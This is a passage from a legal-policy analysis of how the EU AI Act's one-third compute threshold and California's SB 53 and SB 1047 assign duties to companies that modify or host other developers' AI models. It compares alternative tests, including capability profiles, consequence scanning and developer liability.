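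CMS advises companies that stay below the one-third threshold to record why their changes don't make them providers.

The Commission's announcement of its first requests for information doesn't show whether any recipients were modifiers, or whether any modifier has notified the Commission, signed the Code or come under investigation.

Providers whose models were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They also don't have to retrain a model or make it unlearn data if that is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden, but they must disclose and justify this. A modifier that placed its own heavily modified version on the market before 2 August 2025 should have the same deadline.

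The rules are less clear when a company significantly modifies one of these older models after that date. Clifford Chance thinks they apply to the modified model immediately, but expects questions about how this works in practice. The firm notes that the guidelines seem to avoid calling the result a new model, which gives a modifier some room to argue that the original's deadline applies. Clifford Chance's reading is still better, because the modifier is a different provider and its version wasn't on the market before August 2025. A company that heavily modifies R1 and releases the result in 2026 must therefore publish its own training summary by the release date, even if DeepSeek can wait until August 2027.

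## Whether the share of compute shows that a model has changed

The one-third test is a reasonable way to choose which companies must document a modified model, but a poor way to find the modifications that make a model dangerous. Compute measures how much training a company did, and even a small amount can do serious harm. Researchers have proposed alternatives that would catch more dangerous changes, but most are harder for a small firm to apply or for a regulator to check.

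### What the test does well

A modifier can work out its share of compute before it starts training, as long as it knows roughly how much compute the original developer used. It doesn't have to hire testers or predict what customers will do with the model. The AI Office can check the modifier's figure against training logs and bills for processor time. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning* (2025), praise the test as a clear rule that makes compliance predictable, though they would add a risk check. They were writing about the AI Office's consultation proposal, not the final guidelines, but their arguments still apply because they took the proposal to use the same threshold, a third of the original model's compute.

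The test also exempts small firms. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. If every modification made someone a provider, the AI Office would be supervising students and hobbyists. Passing the threshold for DeepSeek V3 takes about 1,000 top-end processors running for almost a month, and a company that can pay for those can also afford to write a summary of its training data. The threshold rises with the original model's compute, so it doesn't penalise companies just for choosing a large model.

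There is some evidence that compute tracks general ability. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) pointed to scaling laws, the regular pattern in which models trained with more compute perform better. They estimated that once fine-tuning reaches 14.4% of the original training compute, it raises a language model's performance by about 2%, a small but statistically significant gain. They therefore recommended counting fine-tuning above 15% toward the compute threshold in an American executive order that President Trump has since revoked.

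Their estimate could justify a threshold lower than a third. It also suggests that most ordinary fine-tuning, which uses far less than 14%, barely changes a model's general ability. But the estimate is an average, and Pistillo and Villalobos note that fine-tuning can have large effects on narrow tasks such as mathematics.

### Small changes with large effects

Studies that Williams and colleagues cite show that fine-tuning that uses little compute can weaken a model's safeguards, sometimes without the modifier intending it. The one-third test would miss nearly all such cases.

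Changes that use little compute can also add ability. Williams and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Davidson and colleagues of techniques for improving a model after its main training. Most raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many by more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. So a modification could use less than a thirtieth of the compute the one-third test requires and still improve a particular benchmark score as much as training the original model with five times the compute. The exact multiples may not hold for today's models.

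Defenders of the test can answer that the figure is only indicative, so the AI Office can still treat a company as a provider if it changed a model significantly with little compute. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the AI Office acknowledged after its consultation that the figure could miss changes that affect risk but use little compute. But the test then loses some of the predictability that made it attractive, because a company whose share of compute is 1% can no longer be sure that it isn't a provider.

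There is a better answer for models without systemic risk, because those who modify them mainly have to write documents. If a company weakened V3's safeguards and the AI Office treated it as a provider, the main result would be better documentation, and the safeguards would still be weak. Someone who removed the safeguards to commit crimes probably wouldn't write the documents at all.

Neither point helps much when the original model has systemic risk, because the modified model then goes without a full risk assessment if the modifier is not treated as a provider.

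It is uncertain how often modifications that use little compute cause harm. Williams and colleagues found verified examples "surprisingly scarce" in early 2025, possibly because it is hard to prove that a modification caused a particular harm.

### Ability that the count leaves out

Companies can also make a model more useful with little or no training. They can write better prompts, connect the model to a search engine, write a program that splits a job among several copies of it, or have it produce many answers and pick the best.

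Pistillo and Villalobos estimate how much training some of these methods replace:

- Using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute when the model answers can replace about 99% of its training compute. For mathematics and coding, even larger increases can replace more.
- Enlarging an existing model and training it further can save 20% to 76% of the compute needed to train a model of that size from scratch.
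- Distillation and similar ways of reusing a trained model can cut the compute needed by up to a factor of ten.

They warn that such estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes. If the factor of ten held, though, a company could distil a model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP that performed like one trained with 2 × 10^25. The first figure is well below the EU's threshold for systemic risk and the second is above it. The Commission doesn't count the compute used to train the larger model whose outputs the smaller one learned from.

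That is more of a problem for the 10^25 threshold than for the one-third test, since a company that distils a new model counts as its developer anyway. The Commission can reduce the problem by designating models below the threshold. Hacker and Holweg would go further and presume that a model distilled from one above a threshold has inherited that model's capabilities, unless there is evidence that it hasn't.

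Prompts and tools don't change a model's weights, so they normally fall under the Act's rules for AI systems rather than its rules for models. The rules for systems are strict only for high-risk uses, so a company could use tools to make a general assistant much more capable and still have few duties.

### Stopping at 32%

Any numerical threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it. Under the one-third test, a company could stop training at 32%, or several companies could share the work, since the guidelines don't add up modifications by different companies. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes a similar tactic for high-risk AI systems, where a company could avoid making a "substantial modification" by steering a system with prompts instead of fine-tuning it, even if the effect is the same.

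This incentive is weak for a model without systemic risk, because few companies would cut short a useful training run just to avoid some documentation. For a model with systemic risk, a modifier at 34% normally has to carry out a full risk assessment, while one at 32% can argue that it has no duties as a provider. A company might well change its plans to avoid the assessment.

Splitting the work into stages shouldn't help a company that pays for all of them itself, and it can't hide that a model has passed 10^25 FLOP. According to Hacker and Holweg, the consultation proposal would have made a company the provider if its training first took the model's total compute past 10^25 FLOP, even if it used less than a third of the original compute. The Commission's final section on modifiers has no such rule, and restoring it would be an easy improvement.

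### The alternatives side by side

A better test would catch dangerous changes that use little compute. A small firm could apply it before releasing a model, and a regulator could verify the result. The table rates the one-third figure and four alternatives.

| Approach | Catches a cheap but dangerous change? | Can a small firm apply it before release? | Can a regulator verify the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
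| Count compute | No | Yes, if it knows the original's compute | Mostly, from training records |
| Compare the two models' abilities | Only if general abilities change | With difficulty | Yes, if it can run both models |
| Count compute and check for new risks | Often, if the danger is foreseeable | Yes, in a simple form | Only partly |
| Make the original developer responsible | Sometimes | It has little to do | Yes, if the developer cooperates |
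| Ask whether the weights changed | Yes, along with every harmless change to them | Yes | Yes, if it has both sets of weights |

### Comparing what the two models can do

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring how differently the original and modified models behave. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published the study in October 2025 with five others and says the experts' work informed the guidelines, but the study doesn't represent the Commission's position. Pacchiardi and colleagues ran no experiments for it. They also set no threshold for counting a modified model as new, because they consider that mostly a policy choice.

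The measure they prefer compares capability profiles. A profile gives a model a level in each of four areas, which *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* lists as attention and scanning; comprehension and expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. Evaluators set the model tasks of known difficulty and estimate its level from how often it succeeds at each difficulty. They then add up the differences between the two models:

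$$d = \sum_{i=1}^{4} \left| C_{o,i} - C_{a,i} \right|,$$

where $C_{o,i}$ is the original model's level in area $i$ and $C_{a,i}$ is the altered model's.

For example, a model might have levels of 3, 3, 3 and 2. After a company trains it on mathematics, the levels are 3, 3, 3.2 and 3.5. The distance is 0.2 + 1.5 = 1.7.

Pacchiardi and colleagues like this measure partly because the distances from several modifications add up, provided the modifications all push each ability in the same direction. If a second company raised the last level from 3.5 to 4, the distance from the original would be 2.2, the first company's 1.7 plus the second's 0.5. A regulator could therefore see how far a chain of small modifications had moved a model, which it can't do with the one-third test. But if the second company instead lowered that level back to 2, the distance would fall to 0.2, although both companies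 had made large changes.

They also describe a measure called CAPA, short for chance adjusted probability agreement, which compares the models' answers to individual multiple-choice questions. Two good models will often agree simply because both are right, so CAPA subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how much the models actually agree and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how much two independent models with the same accuracy would agree. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Take two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. Chance would make them agree about 65% of the time. If they give the same answer 90% of the time, the score is

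$$\frac{0.90 - 0.653}{1 - 0.653} \approx 0.71.$$

This example uses only the chosen answers. The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option, which carries more information.

The two measures can disagree. If a modified model got different questions right but was equally capable overall, its CAPA score would fall but its profile would stay the same. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer profiles because the Act defines general-purpose models by their wide range of abilities. CAPA depends more on the choice of questions, which also makes it better at detecting changes in a chosen subject.

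Profiles have a serious weakness as a safety test. A model trained to stop refusing dangerous requests may be exactly as capable as before, so the distance between its old and new profiles would be close to zero. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's tendencies, and therefore its risks, can change while its abilities stay the same. They suggest adding tendencies to the profile but leave that for future work. Without that addition, their preferred measure could miss the kind of change that most worries critics of the one-third test.

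Producing profiles would also be difficult for a small firm, which would have to test two models. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect the work to be "moderately burdensome" unless researchers find simpler measures that predict the result. A regulator could repeat the tests fairly easily for open-weight models, because it could download both versions.

The simpler measures they consider include cost, compute, the amount and variety of data, and the strength of the modification, such as how many parameters it affected. Before using a measure, a regulator would need experiments showing that it works. Researchers would choose one method of modification, apply it to several models at different strengths, and measure how far each model's profile moved. If the strength of the modification predicted how far the profile moved well enough, the regulator could set a limit on that strength.

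Pacchiardi and colleagues use quantisation as an example and suggest testing three older models at 8, 6 and 4 bits per weight. A regulator can learn almost nothing about quantisation from counting compute, but the number of bits might predict how much ability a model loses. If it does, hosts could eventually have a simple rule for the compressed models they serve.

The same procedure could test the one-third figure itself. One difficulty is that some fine-tuning methods achieve more than others with the same compute. Another is that removing an ability is much easier than adding one, so the same share of compute could have very different effects depending on the company's goal.

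### Adding a check for new risks

Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third threshold but require everyone who modifies a model to check what the change could do. A company would become a provider if it passed the threshold or if its check revealed a major new risk. They call the check consequence scanning and take it from a method engineers use to list the ways a product could fail. Engineers rate each failure by its severity, its likelihood and how hard it would be to notice.

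The table compares their results with those of the compute figure alone.

| Change | Compute figure alone | Hacker and Holweg |
|---|---|---|
| New instructions in the system prompt | Not a provider | Not a provider, unless the instructions create a major risk |
| Letting the model search an ordinary company archive | Not a provider | Not a provider |
| Letting it search nuclear safety files | Not a provider | Provider, if the check reveals a major risk |
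| Light fine-tuning on harmless data | Not a provider | Usually not a provider |
| Light fine-tuning on biased or dangerous data | Not a provider | Provider |
| Reinforcement learning from human or AI ratings | Provider only above a third | Provider, unless tests show that the risks are stable |
| Removing refusals by changing the weights | Usually not a provider | Provider, unless it deals convincingly with the risk |

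This approach works much better for changes that take little compute but are obviously dangerous. A company that fine-tunes a chatbot on hate speech would become a provider even if it used a tiny fraction of the original compute. The approach works less well when the danger is hard to foresee, because a company can't list a consequence it hasn't thought of. Hacker and Holweg themselves point out that even minimal fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour unexpectedly.

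Their treatment of reinforcement learning seems too broad. They cite an estimate that post-training, the training done after the main run, may have made up 40% of the total compute for OpenAI's o1 model. That would be two-thirds of the compute used before it, so another company doing that much training would have passed the one-third threshold anyway. But a small firm might use the same technique with a few thousand ratings to make a chatbot more polite, and would then have to prove that the risks were stable to avoid becoming a provider.

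Hacker and Holweg would not treat a company as a provider for every serious danger. In one of their cases, a factory's AI maintenance assistant relies on outdated manuals, which could lead to a worker being hurt. They would leave this to liability law, because the fault is in the company's choice of documents and testing the model wouldn't reveal it. They would make an exception for catastrophic risks, such as those from a tool that retrieves information for a nuclear power plant.

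Small firms could manage a simple version of the check. Hacker and Holweg suggest that they use templates and follow established codes of conduct. The AI Office would find the results harder to verify. It could see whether a company had done the check, but two careful companies could disagree about whether a risk was "major", and a careless company could write a reassuring assessment whatever the risk.

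They also propose changing the duties that follow the check. Today a modifier either takes on a provider's duties or has none under the rules on models. Under the proposal, companies making substantial changes would evaluate the risks before release, in proportion to the change. Those making minor changes would only analyse the consequences internally and keep records. This would make a wider test easier to justify, because a small company that triggered it would have less work to do.

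A wider test would still have consequences outside the AI Act. Under the EU's revised product liability rules, which member states must adopt by December 2026, a company that substantially modifies a product can become its manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg argue that a modifier who becomes a provider under the AI Act should automatically count as a manufacturer too. The modifier could then be liable for injuries, damage to consumers' property or loss of their data if the part it changed was defective.

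### Making the original developer responsible

Williams and colleagues compare three ways to deal with risky modifications:

1. Regulators could put duties directly on some modifiers, such as testing for dangerous new abilities and reporting incidents.
2. They could require original developers to reduce the risks that other people's modifications create, for example by limiting what customers can change.
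3. They could write no new rules, but explain how liability law applies and publish voluntary advice.

They recommend that regulators start with advice and with duties on original developers. Regulators should also monitor modifiers and be ready to regulate those who can still raise risks to an unacceptable level.

Duties on the original developer suit closed models, because a developer that offers fine-tuning through an API can refuse dangerous training data. This leaves small customers with little to do. A regulator can also inspect a handful of large developers much more easily than thousands of modifiers. But a nervous developer may forbid useful modifications too.

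The approach is much weaker for open-weight models, because their developers can't refuse anyone's training data. Making these developers responsible for every later change would mostly discourage companies from publishing weights. Placing duties directly on modifiers makes more sense, although Williams and colleagues note that modifiers may not know enough about the original model to recognise the risks they create.

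Advice and liability law would cost small firms the least but would also catch the fewest dangerous changes before release, because advice is optional and courts usually act after someone has been hurt.

The EU already places duties on both original developers and those who make the largest modifications. The main gap is that someone can modify an open-weight model in a dangerous way without taking on these duties, as long as the modification uses less than a third of the original compute.

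### Where the model ends

Prompts and search tools raise the question of what counts as changing a model. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory and technical documents. They found no clear and consistent boundary between "model" and "system". They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and its architecture, the structure that connects them, and that a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs.

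Under this definition, fine-tuning changes the model, while a new prompt or a search tool changes only the system. An adapter would count as part of the model because it consists of trained parameters. Hacker and Holweg draw the boundary differently and would sometimes make a company the provider of a model because of a prompt or a collection of documents. Sun and colleagues' boundary fits the Act better because it keeps duties for the product with the company that built it.

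The definition is easy to use because a small firm knows whether it changed the weights, and a regulator with the original and modified weights can compare them. But it only identifies which changes could make a company the provider of a modified model. A regulator would still need another test to decide which changes matter, because counting every change would include hundreds of thousands of harmless fine-tunes along with every dangerous one.

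### A baseline for small firms

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains why the Act's rule for changes to high-risk AI systems doesn't carry over well to general-purpose ones. Under Article 3(23), a change to a high-risk system is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or the system's intended purpose. General-purpose systems usually have no initial assessment of an intended purpose, so there is nothing to compare the change with. Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE with support from members including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in narrow rules, but Pacchiardi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about models.

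Schnurr's hospital example shows why a comparison can also miss effects on other systems. One AI system estimates how risky an operation is, and another uses that estimate to decide when to alert staff after surgery. An update that makes the first system more accurate can make the second less reliable, even though the second hasn't been changed. Likewise, testing a modified model by itself would not reveal every effect on the products that use it.

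Comparing a modified model with the original would still help show whether it has changed. Hacker and Holweg suggest running the same tests on both, and propose a voluntary library of original versions for this purpose. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) includes a sample report of such a comparison. After fine-tuning, the rate at which a model recommended urgent care fell from 29.0% to 10.8%. The sample report leaves the legal significance of that drop to lawyers, since Article 3(23) sets no numerical limit.

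The AI Office could make these comparisons cheaper by testing the most widely used open-weight models itself and publishing the results. The tests would cover refusals and dangerous abilities, and a small firm would only have to run them on its own version. The AI Office could repeat the tests on any model it could download. Companies might train their models to pass, so the AI Office would need to keep some questions secret. It would also have to decide how large a change makes a modifier responsible.

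## How California's SB 53 treats hosts and modifiers

SB 53 imposes duties on companies that train frontier models, so a company that only hosts one has no duties under the act. A company that modifies another company's model is probably covered only if its own training uses more than 10^26 operations. Few modifiers use close to that many, and the Chinese open-weight models with published training figures were also trained with far fewer.

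### The definitions

Section 22757.11 of California's Business and Professions Code contains the act's definitions. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the enacted wording. Four terms matter most here:

- A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks.
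- A frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model, or started to, and who "has used, or intends to use" at least enough computing power to meet that specification.
- A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.
- To deploy a frontier model is to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving someone access mainly to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count.

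Under SB 53, the count toward 10^26 operations includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

Summaries of the act often omit the detail that matters to a modifier. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), for example, describes frontier developers as those who have trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, but leaves out the separate condition about how much computing power the person has used.

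### Whose computing power counts

If a company downloads a model that took more than 10^26 operations to train and fine-tunes it for an afternoon, the result is still a frontier model, because the original training run counts toward the model's total. Whether the company becomes a frontier developer depends on whether that run also counts toward the computing power the company itself is considered to have used.

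On the cumulative reading, the original developer's compute counts toward the modifier's total. The definition of a frontier developer refers to the specification for a frontier model, which includes the original training run. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post published while the bill was before the legislature, claimed that fine-tuners of other companies' models had no obligations. A reader argued for the cumulative reading in a comment, asking why the original run wouldn't count for fine-tuners.

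On the own-compute reading, only the computing operations that a modifier uses itself count toward making it a frontier developer. Under this reading, the paragraph on fine-tuning lists the kinds of work that count, while the definition of a frontier developer limits the total to the company's own work. A company that downloads finished weights hasn't used the processors that trained them, so the original training doesn't count toward its total.

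The own-compute reading fits the wording better. If computing power from the original training run always counted toward the modifier's total, everyone who trained a frontier model would automatically meet the computing power condition, making it redundant. The condition matters only if some people can train a frontier model without using enough computing power themselves to meet it. They are mostly modifiers, along with companies that share a training run.

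On this reading, the fine-tuning paragraph still keeps a developer from avoiding the act by dividing its work into stages. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. Neither stage passes the threshold alone, but their total of 1.2 × 10^26 does. The same goes for a modifier that trains someone else's model in several rounds.

The best argument for the cumulative reading is that courts must interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes. One purpose is to inform the public about models that could cause catastrophes, and a modified frontier model could cause one however little the modifier spent. But the legislature also said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Liberal interpretation can resolve doubts about the wording, but it's a weak reason to ignore a whole condition.

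### Three modifications

The table applies both readings to three companies that modify another company's model. The third company starts from a smaller model, assumed to have taken 2 × 10^25 operations to train.

| Original model | Modifier adds | Total | Frontier developer on the own-compute reading? | Frontier developer on the cumulative reading? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 | 10^24 | 2.01 × 10^26 | No | Yes |
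| 8 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | No | Yes |
| 2 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The company that adds 10^24 operations uses only 1% of California's threshold. If the cumulative reading made it a frontier developer, it would also make one of a student who fine-tuned the model on a few hundred examples. *More on SB 53* cites a count of about 9,100 American companies with sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, hospital systems and retailers. Under that reading, any of them that lightly fine-tuned a frontier model would also become a large frontier developer and have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The legislature is unlikely to have meant to do this without mentioning it.

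The company that adds 3 × 10^25 operations is a harder case for the own-compute reading. Its work creates a frontier model, but there is no frontier developer, because the original developer's 8 × 10^25 operations and the modifier's 3 × 10^25 are each below the threshold. In the EU, the same modifier would have to assess the systemic risks of the whole model, because its compute is 37.5% of the original, above the one-third line. Under the own-compute reading, two unrelated companies could each use 9 × 10^25 operations on one model, and neither would have to report to California.

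This gap is a good reason to amend the act, but the wording still suggests that only the computing power a company used itself counts. The definition requires the person to have used the computing power, and neither company has.

The company that adds 1.2 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer on both readings, even though it modified an existing model, because the act expressly counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as training compute. It becomes a frontier developer at the start of the project, because the definition covers people who intend to use enough computing power. Its transparency report isn't due until it deploys the model.

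Even heavy modification can stay below 10^26 operations. Cursor says 85% of the compute used to train its coding model Composer 2.5 went into the training it added to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Even if K2.5 itself took as many as 10^25 operations to train, the added training would come to about 5.7 × 10^25.

SB 53 adds up the revenue of affiliated companies but has no such rule for their computing power. Two subsidiaries could therefore each run half of a training project and claim to be below the threshold. The parent company would probably still be covered if it had started the project, because the definition includes a person who "initiated the training" and intends to use the required computing power. A court might see the subsidiaries as carrying out the parent's plan.

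### What the committee analyses add

The legislature's papers mostly support the own-compute reading. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, says that a frontier developer must have trained or plan to train a frontier model and must have "access to the level of compute required". An ordinary fine-tuner doesn't have that much. The enacted definition is tighter, though, because it depends on the compute a person used or intends to use. A rich company could have access to enormous computing power and use very little of it on a modification.

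Earlier drafts give a clearer sign of whom legislators meant to cover. In July 2025, according to that month's analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill covered anyone who had trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. By September, legislators had added the condition about the person's own computing power. If they had wanted to cover everyone who trained a frontier model, they could have kept the simpler July wording.

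The September paper's list of definitions omits the paragraph on later fine-tuning, so the committee never explained how the two rules fit together. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the analysis prepared for the Assembly floor, describes the covered companies as those that train models on a specified amount of compute, which is consistent with both readings.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations complained that the bill didn't account for companies that adapt and fine-tune other companies' models. They asked for a clause stating that a frontier developer's obligations don't extend to models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified. The enacted text has no such clause.

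### Why a host has no duties

A cloud company that offers a frontier model through an API, or a repository that lets people download the weights, deploys the model in the ordinary meaning of the act because it makes the model available to third parties for use. But deploying a model doesn't make a company a frontier developer. The duties to publish reports, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk all fall on frontier developers, so they don't apply to a host that hasn't trained any models.

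A laboratory that trains a frontier model on processors rented from a cloud company is still the one training the model and using the computing power. The cloud company would have a comparable role only if it had started the training itself or had a real part in it.

The act is harder to apply to a host that also trains its own frontier models, as Google may do with Gemini. If Gemini makes Google a frontier developer, Google must publish a transparency report before deploying "a new frontier model", and that phrase isn't limited to models Google trained. Read literally, the act could require Google to publish a report on another company's frontier model before adding it to its catalogue.

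The rest of the act makes this literal reading unlikely. A large frontier developer's report must summarise risk assessments made under its framework, which applies to the developer's own frontier models. The duty to report incidents also covers only the developer's own models. Google would therefore probably report on Gemini, and the other developer would report on its own model. Still, the basic report is short, so a cautious host in Google's position could link to the original developer's report or publish one itself.

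### When the original developer is abroad

SB 53 has no clause on where a frontier developer must be based. Clifford Chance's *SB 53* (2025) describes the act as affecting developers that make a frontier model publicly available to Californians. The enacted definitions don't contain that wording, but it is a sensible guide to when California would seek to apply the act.

Imagine that a Chinese company trains an open-weight model with 2 × 10^26 operations and publishes the weights, and that AWS serves the model to customers in San Francisco. The Chinese company meets the definition of a frontier developer and has deployed its model. It must publish a transparency report with

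- its website and a way for people to contact it,
- the model's release date, languages and types of output, and
- the intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

The developer can put all of this in a model card, the document that usually accompanies a release. If the company were a large frontier developer, it would also need a framework and have to summarise its risk assessments in the report.

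California could have difficulty making a foreign developer do this. Its courts would need jurisdiction over the company, and the US Constitution limits how far a state can regulate conduct outside its borders. A developer with paying customers in California, or with a contract to share a cloud company's hosting revenue, would have stronger ties to the state than one that only posted its weights on a public website. If the state won, it would still have to collect the penalty.

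If the Chinese company ignores its duties as developer, none of them pass to AWS. The act doesn't provide for importers, authorised representatives or substitute developers, and it doesn't require a host to check for a transparency report before offering a model. It also has no equivalent of the rule in the EU's guidelines that makes an integrator responsible when the developer has excluded the EU.

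AWS could voluntarily report a critical safety incident through the channel that the Office of Emergency Services must provide for frontier developers and the public. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. Voluntary reporting is a weak substitute for a duty to report when the host has the logs. The developer has 15 days to report from the day it discovers an incident, so the deadline might never begin if AWS saw the incident and didn't tell the developer.

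A host can still have duties under other laws. SB 53 states that its obligations add to those under existing law, so complying with the act or falling outside it wouldn't by itself protect a host such as AWS from an ordinary negligence claim.

### Chinese open-weight models and the threshold

The difficulty of reaching a foreign developer matters only if its model is a frontier model. The table gives the estimated compute for the main training runs of four Chinese models, calculated from their developers' published figures using the usual approximation of six operations per active parameter per token.

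| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 | 4.8% |
| GLM-5 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 | 6.8% |

These estimates leave out reinforcement learning and other later training, which also count toward the threshold of 10^26 operations. But Z.ai would have reached that threshold only if its later training had used nearly 14 times as much compute as GLM-5's main run. DeepSeek would have had to train V3 on about 450 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as it used.

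Newer models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro may have taken considerably more compute to train, so the table can't show that they are below the threshold. But even a model with twice GLM-5's active parameters and twice its training data would take about 2.7 × 10^25 operations, a little over a quarter of the threshold.

The Assembly committee's September analysis lists DeepSeek R1 as an example of a modern frontier model, alongside models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. R1 almost certainly isn't a frontier model under the act, though calling it one is reasonable in everyday speech. DeepSeek built it from V3 and would have needed vastly more compute to cross the act's threshold. The industry groups, which wanted the bill to focus on a model's risk instead of its developer's size, also used DeepSeek as their example of a small company with an influential and possibly risky model. But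 removing the revenue condition would not have brought R1 under the act.

SB 53 imposes no duties on AWS for R1 or models of similar size, because AWS only hosts them, and none on DeepSeek, because its model is too small. In its findings, the legislature noted that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that further legislation may be needed.

### Substantially modified versions

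The duty to publish a transparency report also applies when a frontier developer deploys "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". If OpenAI released a frontier model in January and a heavily retrained version in June, it would need a report for each.

The act doesn't define how much modification is substantial. A large frontier developer must explain in its published framework how it decides when its own models have changed enough to require a new report. One developer might choose a percentage increase in training compute, while another might look for higher scores on tests of dangerous abilities. Fine-tuning that uses little compute but makes a model much better at cyberattacks could be substantial under the second approach and not the first.

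Large frontier developers therefore help write the rule that applies to them. Once they publish it, the rule has some force because they can be penalised for breaking their own frameworks, though a vague standard would be harder to enforce. Smaller frontier developers must also produce reports for substantially modified versions, but they don't have to publish a framework, so they have no definition of "substantially modified" to follow, either in the statute or of their own.

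*More on SB 53* warns that the original developer might have to publish a new report after someone else modifies its model. The developer might not know about the modification and, if the model is open-weight, might not be able to identify who made it. The post recommends adding one sentence to rule out this requirement, much as the industry groups did.

The sentence would have been useful, but the danger is smaller than the post suggests. The report is due before or when the frontier developer deploys the modified version. If a startup downloads a model, changes it and releases the result, the startup, not the original developer, deploys that version. It makes little sense to require a company to publish a report before a release it doesn't know about.

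The more serious problem is that the law may not require anyone to report on the modified model. If the startup added 10^24 operations to a model that took 2 × 10^26, it isn't a frontier developer under the reading that counts only its own compute. The original developer's report describes the model before the change, so users of the modified version could be relying on a description of safeguards that the startup has removed.

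The result could differ if the modifier is already a frontier developer because of another model. Suppose Google fine-tuned another company's frontier model with 10^24 operations and offered the result to customers. If the change was large enough, Google would be a frontier developer deploying a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model. The case for requiring a report is stronger here than for plain hosting, because Google made the changes and can describe them. One objection is that the framework rules refer only to the developer's own frontier models, but a version that Google trained further could reasonably count as one of Google's.

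The original developer can also have to report when a customer fine-tunes its model through an API, because the developer makes the new version available to that customer. The developer would have to compare the change with the standard in its framework. Most customers' changes are presumably too small to require a report, but a developer that offers this service needs a standard it can apply to thousands of versions.

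### How SB 1047 would have treated modifiers

California's legislature had already passed a bill that dealt with fine-tuning directly, SB 1047, also written by Senator Scott Wiener. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, objecting that it focused on the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialised ones might turn out to be just as dangerous.

SB 1047 applied to "covered models", according to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). A model was covered if training it took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. A fine-tuned version of a covered model was also covered if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The bill's definition of a developer expressly included companies that did this much fine-tuning.

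The cost condition would rarely have protected a modifier. At the speed the European Commission assumes for an Nvidia H100 processor, 3 × 10^25 operations take about 17 million processor-hours. The modifier would have had to rent each processor for less than 60 cents an hour to keep the cost under $10 million.

SB 1047 also required the original developer to take reasonable care to prevent "derivatives" of its covered model from causing critical harm. Derivatives included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software and copies fine-tuned below the fine-tuning threshold. Read literally, however, the final wording counted a lightly fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), which analysed a June version of the bill, lists no such cost condition, so the later amendment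 probably introduced the problem by mistake.

An earlier draft of SB 1047 used a relative test, like the EU's. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, quotes an amendment under which a model stopped being a derivative once fine-tuning used more than 25% of the original model's compute. If the original model took 10^27 operations to train, the threshold would have been 2.5 × 10^26, more than eight times the fixed amount in the later version.

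SB 1047 would have given these results in the three cases from the table, assuming the projects also met its cost conditions:

- The company adding 10^24 operations to a 2 × 10^26 model would not have become its developer. The original developer would have kept its duties if the modified copy counted as a derivative.
- The company adding 3 × 10^25 to an 8 × 10^25 model would have escaped the fine-tuning rule, because the original wasn't a covered model. Whether the combined total of 1.1 × 10^26 made the result a covered model would have been open to argument.
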